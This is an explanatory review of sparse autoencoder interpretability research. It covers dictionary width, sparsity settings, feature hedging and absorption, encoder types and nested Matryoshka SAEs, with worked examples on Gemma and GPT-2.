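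The SAEs in Peng and colleagues have a fixed allowance for latent activity, which also helps explain how a general latent can exist beside its specific ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* rules this out under the standard loss, which penalizes all latent activity. With a generous fixed allowance, a separate latent for the general feature adds no penalty. The widest Gemini dictionary in Peng and colleagues has 114,762 pairs in which a broad latent usually fires whenever a narrower one does, such as food and potatoes, or jazz and John Coltrane. Even with the standard loss, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* found that real SAEs sometimes break its predictions, typically with pairs like these.

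### A map series that keeps its large towns

These dictionaries resemble a good series of maps more than any of the earlier dictionaries do. A road map shows the large towns, and a more detailed map shows the same towns and adds the villages. The letters in a word and the country a city is in provide an independent check.

However, over 1,100 latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary, more than a quarter, have no match at one or more larger widths. In the USGS prototype, the scale tags ensure that every feature on a coarse map also appears on the more detailed ones.

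The missing "a" latent has a closer counterpart in labeling. If a cartographer may print only one label at any spot, a small-scale map can show "London" there, but a larger-scale map with room for the boroughs shows their names instead. If two labels are allowed, "London" stays on both maps. In the first case the city still exists and only its label is missing, so the solution is to allow more labels rather than print a larger map.

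The threshold of 0.7 is loose, since it allows two directions to be 46 degrees apart. Peng and colleagues also compare each wider dictionary with the narrow one separately, so a narrow latent could match one direction at width 8,192 and a perpendicular one at 131,072. This is probably rare, but a "persistent" latent doesn't necessarily stay in place throughout the series. The paper reports results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, and for a stricter rule that rejects any latent with more than one possible partner.

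Text embeddings may also be an easy case. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for SAEs trained on embeddings than for those trained on language-model activations. An embedding summarizes a whole text, so fewer features like the hundred versions of "the" that Bricken and colleagues found in one of their dictionaries are useful for representing it. Peng and colleagues call residual streams the natural next test.

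The theorem covers any dictionary with a low enough loss, but an SAE chooses its active latents with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an encoder this simple probably cannot find the best sparse description even when the right dictionary is known, and that it is unclear whether SAEs learn dictionaries for which the best description is unique.

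### How far this conflicts with the GPT-2 results

Much of the apparent conflict with Leask and colleagues arises because the two studies compared dictionaries in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues showed that a wider dictionary adds latents, while Peng and colleagues found that most of a narrower dictionary's latents persist in a wider one. The findings are compatible, just as a map series can add villages and keep its towns.

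The two groups do disagree about which dictionary contains the mixtures. Leask and colleagues break up the latents of a wide dictionary, while Peng and colleagues break up those of narrow ones, using the latents of their widest Gemini SAE as stand-ins for atomic features. For example, one latent at width 4,096 fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise. Peng and colleagues closely rebuild its direction from 17 latents at width 131,072, including a separate latent for each of the three subjects.

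This account of that latent is convincing, but it can't show that the stand-ins are atomic. Any direction in the widest dictionary is a single "atom" by construction, and the experiment has no wider dictionary that could split it. At least one of the stand-ins looks as if it could be split further, since the best latent for words beginning with "ac" is also the best one for "ak".

The angles between related latents provide better evidence. These latents may point in similar directions because they share a component, such as "San Francisco" in latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, rather than because their effects are similar. If so, the similarity should fade once that component has its own latent. Among 22 Gemini latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072. The number of active latents also doubled, so this comparison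 doesn't isolate the effect of width either.

On this account, the wide GPT-2 dictionaries had many composed latents because they used only about 43 latents per token, and Peng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's dictionaries, with up to 300, were also too sparse. Without an independent estimate of K, this explanation could become hard to refute, because someone can blame any composed latent on too few active latents. Training a meta-SAE on the widest Gemini dictionary would be a fairer test. If that dictionary's latents are close to atomic, the meta-SAE should explain far less variance than the 55% explained for GPT-2.

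## One network, different sparsity settings and encoders

Someone training an SAE has to choose a sparsity setting and an encoder type, the rule that determines which latents fire, as well as a width, much as a cartographer has to choose a projection and a subject as well as a scale. These choices can matter as much as the width. Peng and colleagues restored a narrow dictionary's missing latent for words beginning with "a" just by letting more latents fire.

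### What sparsity costs

Researchers usually show the effect of sparsity as a curve. They fix the width, train several SAEs with different sparsity coefficients, and plot each one's L0 against how well it reconstructs the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models that includes a series for comparing these curves across widths. The series has six widths, doubling from 16,384 (2^14) to 524,288 (2^19), with matching sparsity coefficients at every width.

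The sparsity term in these SAEs counts the active latents, and the coefficient sets the penalty for each one. Lieberum and colleagues scale the activations to an average squared length of 1, so at a coefficient of 0.0006, an extra active latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.06% of that average. In the 9B model, this coefficient left about 50 latents active per token. They judge accuracy mainly by how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions, and wider SAEs do better at any given L0.

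*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives a sense of the trade-off in numbers. It reports the residual error of SAEs with 8,192 latents on a standard collection of captioned photographs:

| Network | 32 active latents | 64 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE base (text embeddings) | 0.188 | 0.162 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 3 1B (language) | 0.277 | 0.234 | 0.201 |
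| DINOv2 base (images) | 0.392 | 0.348 | 0.301 |

Letting four times as many latents fire removes only about a quarter of the error. Widening the dictionary also reduces the error slowly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found that, on astrophysics and computer science texts, the error is proportional to the width raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18, so each doubling of the width removes 8% to 12% of the error.

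The best-known formula that combines both settings comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which fitted it to SAEs for OpenAI's GPT-4. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, and with the constants rounded, the error is

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the width grows, and shrinks faster when $k$ is larger. The second doesn't depend on the width at all. An error of 1 corresponds to always guessing the average activation. For the narrowest and widest dictionaries in the Gemma series, the formula would give:

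| Active latents | Error at 16,384 latents | Error at 524,288 latents | Error that no width removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

These figures are for GPT-4, not Gemma, and the formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. Larger language models also need wider SAEs to reach the same error. The last column is extrapolated, but it implies that at a fixed sparsity an SAE cannot reconstruct part of the activations, however wide its dictionary is.

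### Too few active latents

Every map scale is a reasonable compromise between detail and economy, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that not every point on such a curve is. In their view, a given network and width have a correct L0, and an SAE held below it learns wrong directions.

The simplest example has two features at right angles, each with strength 1. In 40% of inputs only the first is present, in 40% both are, and in 20% neither is. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input.

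- If the first latent points exactly along the first feature, it rebuilds the inputs with that feature alone and misses the second feature in the others. The average squared error is 0.4.
- If its direction tilts to 0.6 parts of the first feature and 0.4 parts of the second, the error is 0.31 on inputs with the first feature alone and 0.08 on inputs with both. The average falls to 0.15.

The tilted direction matches neither feature, but training moves the latent toward it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the other latent fixed on the second feature. If that latent can move too, the error falls to zero, with one latent for the first feature and a composed latent for the pair. They also prove, more generally, that when features are at right angles and some inputs contain more of them than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from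 it.

Their larger simulation has 50 features, of which 11 are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all of them. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others mixed features together, and with an L0 of 5, this mixing affected every latent. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to five latents per input, had an error of 4.88. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

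The mixtures follow the correlations between features. A latent picks up a positive amount of each feature that tends to occur with its own and a negative amount of each feature that tends to be absent when its own is present. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", even though Harry Potter is irrelevant to French poetry. Researchers who increase such a latent's activation to change a model's behavior may push the model into a state that never occurs naturally.

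It's safer to start training with L0 too high than too low, because raising L0 later doesn't fully fix what an SAE learned at a low L0. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and was raised to 11 kept many wrong latents, while one that started at 20 and was lowered to 11 learned the correct features.

The right L0 also depends on the width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the right L0 fell to 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were present. This supports the suspicion that the widest GPT-2 SAEs were too sparse, since their L0 stayed level as the width grew.

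Nobody knows the true number of features per token in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for indirect signs that an SAE's L0 is wrong. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. In the simulation, the average cosine similarity between latents, ignoring signs, was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also scored best at about that L0 on a benchmark of over 100 labeled classification tasks, which tests how well a few latents can predict each label. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

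This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, since the labels in the benchmark don't depend on any SAE. The evidence for a single right L0 is weaker. In one Gemma layer, the average similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely.

### Too few latents

Leaving a feature out of a dictionary can shift the latents that remain, whereas a map that leaves out a village still shows the nearby town in the right place. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this shift hedging, because a remaining latent includes a bit of the missing feature, which the dictionary has no room to represent properly.

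An SAE with a single latent was trained on two features at right angles. The first was present in 25% of inputs. The second appeared only alongside the first, in 20% of those inputs. The latent should have represented the first feature and ignored the second, but its direction contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Let the direction contain $t$ parts of the second feature for each part of the first. Leaving out the constant vector and the sparsity penalty, the average squared error is

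$$\frac{0.20\,t^2 + 0.05\,(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}$$

This is 0.050 at $t = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 0.038 at $t = 0.24$. The merging happens because the features occur together, and similar directions play no part, unlike in the merging of latents C and D in the earlier two-neuron example. When the second feature occurred more often without the first than with it, the latent took on a negative amount of the second feature. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in either case.

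To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B, kept training it, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should move along those of the new latents, which take over what the old ones were covering. This movement was much larger than chance in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest SAE they tested. L0 had a much smaller effect than width.

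*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. An optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies a lot while the latents are inactive. But if "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, a dictionary with a "dog" latent and no "labrador" latent has to mix some of the labrador direction into the "dog" latent, even if the two directions are at right angles.

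A latent can persist across widths, in Peng and colleagues' sense, even if hedging makes its direction slightly off in the narrower autoencoders. In the example with $t = 0.24$, the latent's cosine similarity with the correct direction is still 0.97, far above the matching threshold of 0.7.

### The shape of a concept

The encoder turns scores into activations, and different types do this differently. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe three common types in terms of geometric projection, which replaces a list of scores with the nearest list in some permitted set. A ReLU encoder permits any list without negative numbers. TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries be above zero. JumpReLU, the type in Gemma Scope, combines the ReLU rule with an on/off switch at a learned threshold. The results for two lists of scores are:

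| Encoder | Scores of 3, 2, −2 | Scores of 1, 0.5, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| TopK with $k$ = 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 | 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each rule limits the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can cleanly pick out a concept only if such a boundary separates it from the rest. A TopK latent fires when its score is among the $k$ highest, which gives it a wedge-shaped region suited to concepts that lie at different angles. But TopK uses $k$ latents for every input, which builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of them.

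Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each concept is a cluster of points. In the first test, the points lie on a plane and some clusters are closer to the center than others. No straight line separates the inner clusters from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster, but no higher than 0.5 for an inner one. TopK's scores were mediocre for both.

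In the second test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK could explain 80% of the variance in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small $k$ worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU did much better, because they can use more latents on some inputs than on others.

Hindupur and colleagues also built a fourth type, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation vector is to a learned point. It had perfect scores on both clusters in the first test. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, it had a perfect latent for each part of speech, and on an image model its best latents were also the most specific. This success isn't surprising, since they designed SpaDE for such data, and they don't claim it is the best SAE in general. The concepts in their tests are also mutually exclusive, whereas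 several features are usually present at once in a language model. The tests show convincingly that the encoder limits what an SAE can find, but they don't show how many real features each type misses.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and those that treat them as points. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A method based on directions can cover the circle with a group of latents that span its plane, while a method based on points can place landmarks around it. The two dictionaries would share no entries, though both could be accurate.

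Smaller details of the encoder also affect the directions that an SAE learns. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, consider an SAE in which each encoder row equals its decoder direction and no constant is added to the scores. Suppose two latents with cosine similarity $\rho$ fire at strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ and together reconstruct a vector exactly. The encoder's score for the first latent is then $z_1 + \rho z_2$, which equals $z_1$ only if $\rho$ is zero. Training therefore pushes latents that fire together toward right angles. If the encoder can also learn a constant to add to each score, the constant can cancel $\rho z_2$ on average, and the latents' directions can still overlap. SAEs for a small language model behaved as this argument predicts. A low cosine similarity between latents of two SAEs may therefore partly reflect a difference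 between their encoders.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. If this error consisted only of features without latents, a linear function of the activation vector should predict much of it, since each missing feature has its own direction. They fitted such a function for each of many public SAEs, including those in Gemma Scope, and tested it on separate tokens. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE.

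They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In middle layers of Gemma 2, at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, as we would expect if new latents were filling gaps. The nonlinear error hardly changed. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little, though there were fewer SAEs to compare.

This might explain the part of the error that no width removes, if the nonlinear error really is different in kind. Engels and colleagues tested that by training new SAEs on each part separately. The differences were modest. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and written descriptions of its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. Using a slower, better method to choose latents from the same dictionary reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear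 part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Leask and colleagues' "make sure" latent shows that a wider SAE can fill a gap, but much of the remaining error seems like an area that stays blank on every map in a series.

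### No agreed tolerance

Lieberum and colleagues note that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, so SAEs do not yet have an equivalent of the 1/50-inch limit in the map accuracy standard. A limit on average reconstruction error, the obvious candidate, would have several problems.

In Gemma Scope, SAEs for the residual stream and SAEs for single components of a layer left roughly similar shares of the variance unexplained, but errors in the residual stream harmed the model's predictions more, probably because all the later layers read from it. The SAEs were most accurate on formulaic mathematics and least accurate on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, presumably because they had learned mostly from English.

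A more basic problem is that almost any latents can give a perfect reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this even for data in which every activation vector lies along one line. Suppose a dictionary has two latents on opposite sides of the line, each 80 degrees away from it. Equal amounts of the two add up to a vector along the line, because their sideways parts cancel. A second dictionary can do the same with latents whose sideways parts lie in a third dimension. Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly with two active latents, but the cosine similarity between any latent in one and any latent in the other is only about 0.03.

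Removing one latent leaves the sideways part of its partner uncancelled and raises the squared error to more than eight times the squared length of the original vector. A penalty on the sum of the activations would discourage such solutions, since each latent has to fire at nearly three times the strength of the original, but TopK has no such penalty.

A map tester checks individual crossroads, not the average appearance of the sheet. Testing an SAE the same way would mean checking individual latents against properties that people can establish independently, with a pass mark chosen in advance. The benchmark of labeled tasks comes closest to this, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to compare SAEs, not to pass or fail them. In their simulation with an L0 of 5, an error limit of 3 would have passed the wrong dictionary and failed the correct one.

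### Projection or theme?

A natural reply to these differences is that maps of the same scale also differ in projection and theme. The comparison with projections can be taken quite literally, because a formula converts one dictionary's activations into another's. We multiply the activation of each active latent in the first dictionary by its decoder direction, add the results, and run the second dictionary's encoder on the sum. The activation space thus plays the role that latitude and longitude play for maps. In the earlier two-neuron example, A at 4 and B at 3 give the vector (4, 3), which the wide dictionary represents as C at 5.

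The conversion is exact only if the first dictionary rebuilds the vector exactly. Otherwise its errors carry over, and the second encoder can magnify them, because a small error can move a score across the threshold below which scores are set to zero. The formula for converting a Mercator map has neither problem.

A more serious limitation is that the conversion can work even when the latents are wrong. The two dictionaries built from nearly perpendicular latents convert into each other perfectly because each reconstructs every vector. A successful conversion shows that both dictionaries preserve the activations, but it does not show that the latents of either one correspond to anything in the network.

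The encoder type is more like a map's theme than its scale. No formula converts a road map into a geological map, but this isn't a problem, since both can be accurate and each has a legend showing what it covers. A ReLU dictionary and a TopK dictionary may similarly pick out different concepts from the same activations. But unlike a geologist, who knows that the map leaves out roads, someone who trains a ReLU dictionary usually doesn't know which concepts a flat boundary fails to separate.

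The mixtures caused by a low L0 or a narrow dictionary don't fit either comparison. A latent can include a negative amount of another feature, whereas changing a map's theme doesn't mix its towns together. In the simulations, where the correct features are known, these mixtures are errors. They are harder to prove in a real language model, but labeled tasks and tests that add new latents can reveal them without a complete list of the network's features.

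## First-letter latents with gaps, and nested dictionaries built to close them

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested the public Gemma Scope SAEs on the first letters of words. One of these SAEs, for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", even though Gemma can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires instead.

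This is called feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific latent captures instead. Unlike in ordinary splitting, the general latent remains and appears intact. Its strongest examples are all S-words, so someone reading them has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

### Where the letter went

To trace the missing information, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, and each one gives a direction in activation space, such as the direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

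They then checked whether Gemma uses this. They gave the model a few worked examples of naming a word's first letter, followed by a new word, and measured the gap between its score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 on "short" reduced this gap far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching it off had no significant effect. So the model was relying on first-letter information carried by the word's own latent.

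Measuring this across many SAEs takes several steps:

1. Find the latents that stand for a letter. There may be more than one, since some SAEs have separate latents for capital "L" and small "l". Chanin and colleagues add latents to a classifier one at a time and count an extra one only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that all of these latents miss but the probe classifies correctly.
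3. For each of these words, find the latent whose removal does most harm to the model's spelling. The word counts as absorbed if that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe gets right.

If the probe recognizes 500 S-words, the S latent misses 100 of them, and 60 of those pass the third step, the absorption rate is 60/500, or 0.12.

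Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The absorption rate was higher with about 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and it rose as L0 fell. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a rate of 0.49 for an ordinary SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, so about half the words that the probe got right were absorbed.

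Raising L0 only partly solves the problem. At a low L0, the letter latents are rarely wrong when they fire but miss many words, and at a high L0 they fire on many words that begin with other letters. On average, F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest available.

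The measurement probably understates the problem, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed letter or where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17. By then Gemma has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so changing the activations at the word itself has no effect. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the data, but they argue that a wide range of values would give similar results.

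### Why the loss rewards a gap

Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and adds them when it processes the word "short". As with "blue" and "square", a single merged latent reconstructs the sum exactly, with a total activation of about 1.41 instead of the 2 that separate latents would need. The loss is therefore lower by about 0.59 times the sparsity coefficient if the S latent does not activate.

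The S latent can't disappear, because the SAE still uses it to represent other words that start with S. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the general feature occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With no gap, the activations sum to 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 on average. With a gap, they sum to 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27.

Training can also reach the gap in small steps. Let the "short" latent take over a share δ of the S direction, so that the S latent fires at 1 − δ. The sum of activations is then

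$$\sqrt{1+\delta^2} + (1-\delta)$$

This falls throughout, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the absorbing latent's decoder direction may grow longer than 1, so the sum falls from 2 to 1. An ordinary encoder can produce the gap if the S latent's encoder row is the S direction minus the "short" direction, which gives a score of 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short".

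SAEs trained on the simulated data recovered all four features when the features occurred independently. The gap appeared when one feature occurred only with another. It also appeared in an SAE with a fixed limit on active latents and no penalty on their strength, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another to be active.

If the general feature varies in strength, the result is messier:

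| Strength of the general feature | Strength of the specific feature | Specific latent | General latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0 |

Here the specific latent always contributes about 0.78 of the general feature, and the general latent contributes the rest. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

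In all these cases, the general latent's decoder direction stays correct and only its encoder changes. Matching latents across widths by decoder direction, as Leask and colleagues did, therefore can't detect a gap. An S latent that fails to fire on hundreds of S words could have a cosine similarity of 1 with an S latent that has no gaps. Comparing the inputs on which latents fire, as Peng and colleagues also did, is a better check.

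*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in a nearly opposite sense, for a dictionary that represents a family such as apple, banana and pear by one shared direction and loses the separate fruits. The specific latents go missing, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' case the general latent has gaps, failing to fire on some inputs it should cover. If $k$ members are active and each has a part of size $\alpha$ that the others don't share, using only the shared latent gives a lower loss when the sparsity coefficient exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. With two members and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5.

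### Latents that fire only inside another

The same pressure explains a rule in Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) that an optimal dictionary has no latent that fires only when another latent fires. The rule holds for any angle between the two latents' directions, unless the directions are identical.

Extending the calculation with δ shows why. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ and a small share δ of the general direction moves into the specific latent, the general latent fires δ less and the specific one fires about ρδ more. The sum of activations falls by about (1 − ρ)δ and the reconstruction doesn't change, so a slightly better dictionary exists unless ρ is 1. This works only because the general latent is always on when the specific one is. If "labrador" appeared without "dog", the altered latent would add some "dog" where there was none.

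A dictionary can avoid the problem by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, which is splitting, or by keeping a "dog" latent that fires on every dog except labradors, which is absorption. Dorrell points out that absorption is just splitting with a leftover category. In both cases, no latent fires only when another does. As width grows without limit, the same loss keeps splitting latents further.

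Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small. The 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of a sample of web text form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations. The test is lenient, because a single token on which the specific latent fires alone can be enough for a pair to pass.

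However, the test can fail. Dorrell applied the same SAE, trained on layer 8, to activations from other layers and found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and 3 at layer 10. Violations also appeared on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". In a French article it fires almost everywhere, so latents for ordinary grammar fire only when it does. This hierarchy came from using the dictionary on the wrong text. On English web text, one of these grammar latents fired 2,129 times, and the foreign-word latent did not fire on 2,115 of those occasions.

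### A symbol that skips some towns

A map can leave things out without being wrong, unless its legend implies that they are included. If, according to the legend, a black dot marks every town of more than 10,000 people, but Bergen has no dot, the map is wrong. Anyone who uses the dots to count towns or plan deliveries will make a mistake.

One reply is that the map is fine and only its legend is wrong. Many atlases mark capitals with a star and other towns with a dot. Perhaps latent 6510 likewise correctly means "S-words without their own latent". On this reading the dictionary has lost nothing, because latent 1085 supplies the missing S direction and the reconstruction of "short" is as good as before. Adding up the S direction across all the active latents would give the right answer.

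This is a fair defense of the dictionary as a whole, but not, I think, of a single latent. An atlas prints "other towns" in its legend, but people label latents from examples and would write "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues needed a probe trained on labeled words to find the exceptions, and anyone with such a probe can detect S-words without the latent. Spelling is also an easy case, since we can tell from the label "short" that the word starts with S. A latent for one unusual kind of deception might have no label that connects it with deception, and someone watching only the general deception latent would miss that kind.

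The exceptions also change with the width. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model that writes children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent doesn't fire on "Lily", which has its own latent. Both would probably be labeled "female words", which doesn't show the exception. On maps, "other towns" can also mean different towns on different sheets, but the reader can see which towns are starred on each.

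Partial absorption makes the revised legend harder to write. A latent that fires at 0.22 on "short" and 1.00 on other S-words neither includes "short" nor excludes it. Its legend entry would have to be "however much of the S direction the other active latents haven't already supplied", which describes how the dictionary splits that direction among its latents more than it describes a property of the word.

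The gaps may also make it harder to change the model's behavior. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name a wrong first letter by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's. The edits changed Gemma's answer completely for some words and not at all for others, and they worked better with the narrower SAEs. Absorption would explain both results, though they didn't test whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

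### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed a kind of SAE to close these gaps. They call it a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and the first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activations without help from the others. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. In the notation used earlier, the loss is

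$$L = \sum_m \left( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda\,S_m(f) \right)$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ measures the activity of those latents. The main experiments used an encoder that keeps a fixed average number of active latents, so they needed no sparsity term.

To see the effect on "short", suppose the S latent comes first and the "short" latent second. There are two nested dictionaries, one with just the S latent and one with both. With λ at 0.1, the losses on this word are:

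| Behavior on "short" | Ordinary loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|
| S latent fires | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| S latent stays silent | 0.14 | 2.14 |

In the nested version, if the S latent doesn't fire, the inner dictionary has no active latents, so its error is 2 instead of 1. That increase outweighs the small reduction in activity. The outer latents can't make up for the inactive S latent because the inner dictionary doesn't include them.

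Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with several ordinary designs. The closest comparison is with an ordinary SAE that uses the same encoder and has the same width and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

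The nested SAE was two percentage points less accurate, a small loss for removing nine-tenths of the absorption. At higher L0, the two SAEs degraded Gemma's predictions by about the same small amount. The nested latents were also better at isolating single concepts, such as when removing gender from a classifier of professions. They had less in common with one another too, and in a separate experiment a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance of their directions, compared with 55% for an ordinary SAE. On most measures the nested SAEs improved or held steady from 4,000 latents to 65,000, while other designs often got worse.

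On models that play chess and Othello, where the true state of the board is known, the nested SAEs did no better than other SAEs, and did slightly worse at high L0. They also took about 50% longer to train.

### What the inner dictionaries get wrong

The inner dictionaries are narrow, so they are prone to hedging, and Chanin and colleagues later found that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging. With hedging, the inner S latent includes a little of the "short" direction. Hedging adds a positive amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, whereas absorption adds a negative amount.

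The two errors have opposite signs and can partly cancel, so Chanin and colleagues gave each nested dictionary's loss its own weight. In a simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary produced nearly perfect latents. A much larger weight caused hedging, and a weight of zero caused absorption. For Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested dictionaries with 128 to 32,768 latents. Results on several benchmarks were best when each dictionary had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which gave the smallest a weight of 0.32. Larger weights worked better on a benchmark for removing misleading correlations, and they couldn't explain why. They also showed that no single weight can always cancel both errors, since each family of features may need its own.

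Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared nested SAEs with an alternative that takes much less compute. The order of the latents in an ordinary SAE has no effect on its output, so they sorted them by average squared activation and kept only the first 16,000 or 32,000. The nested SAEs reconstructed activations better when cut down in this way, but a language model's descriptions predicted the activity of ordinary latents better than that of nested ones. Bussmann and colleagues, using a different layer and test, found the two about equally interpretable, so it is uncertain whether nesting makes latents less interpretable.

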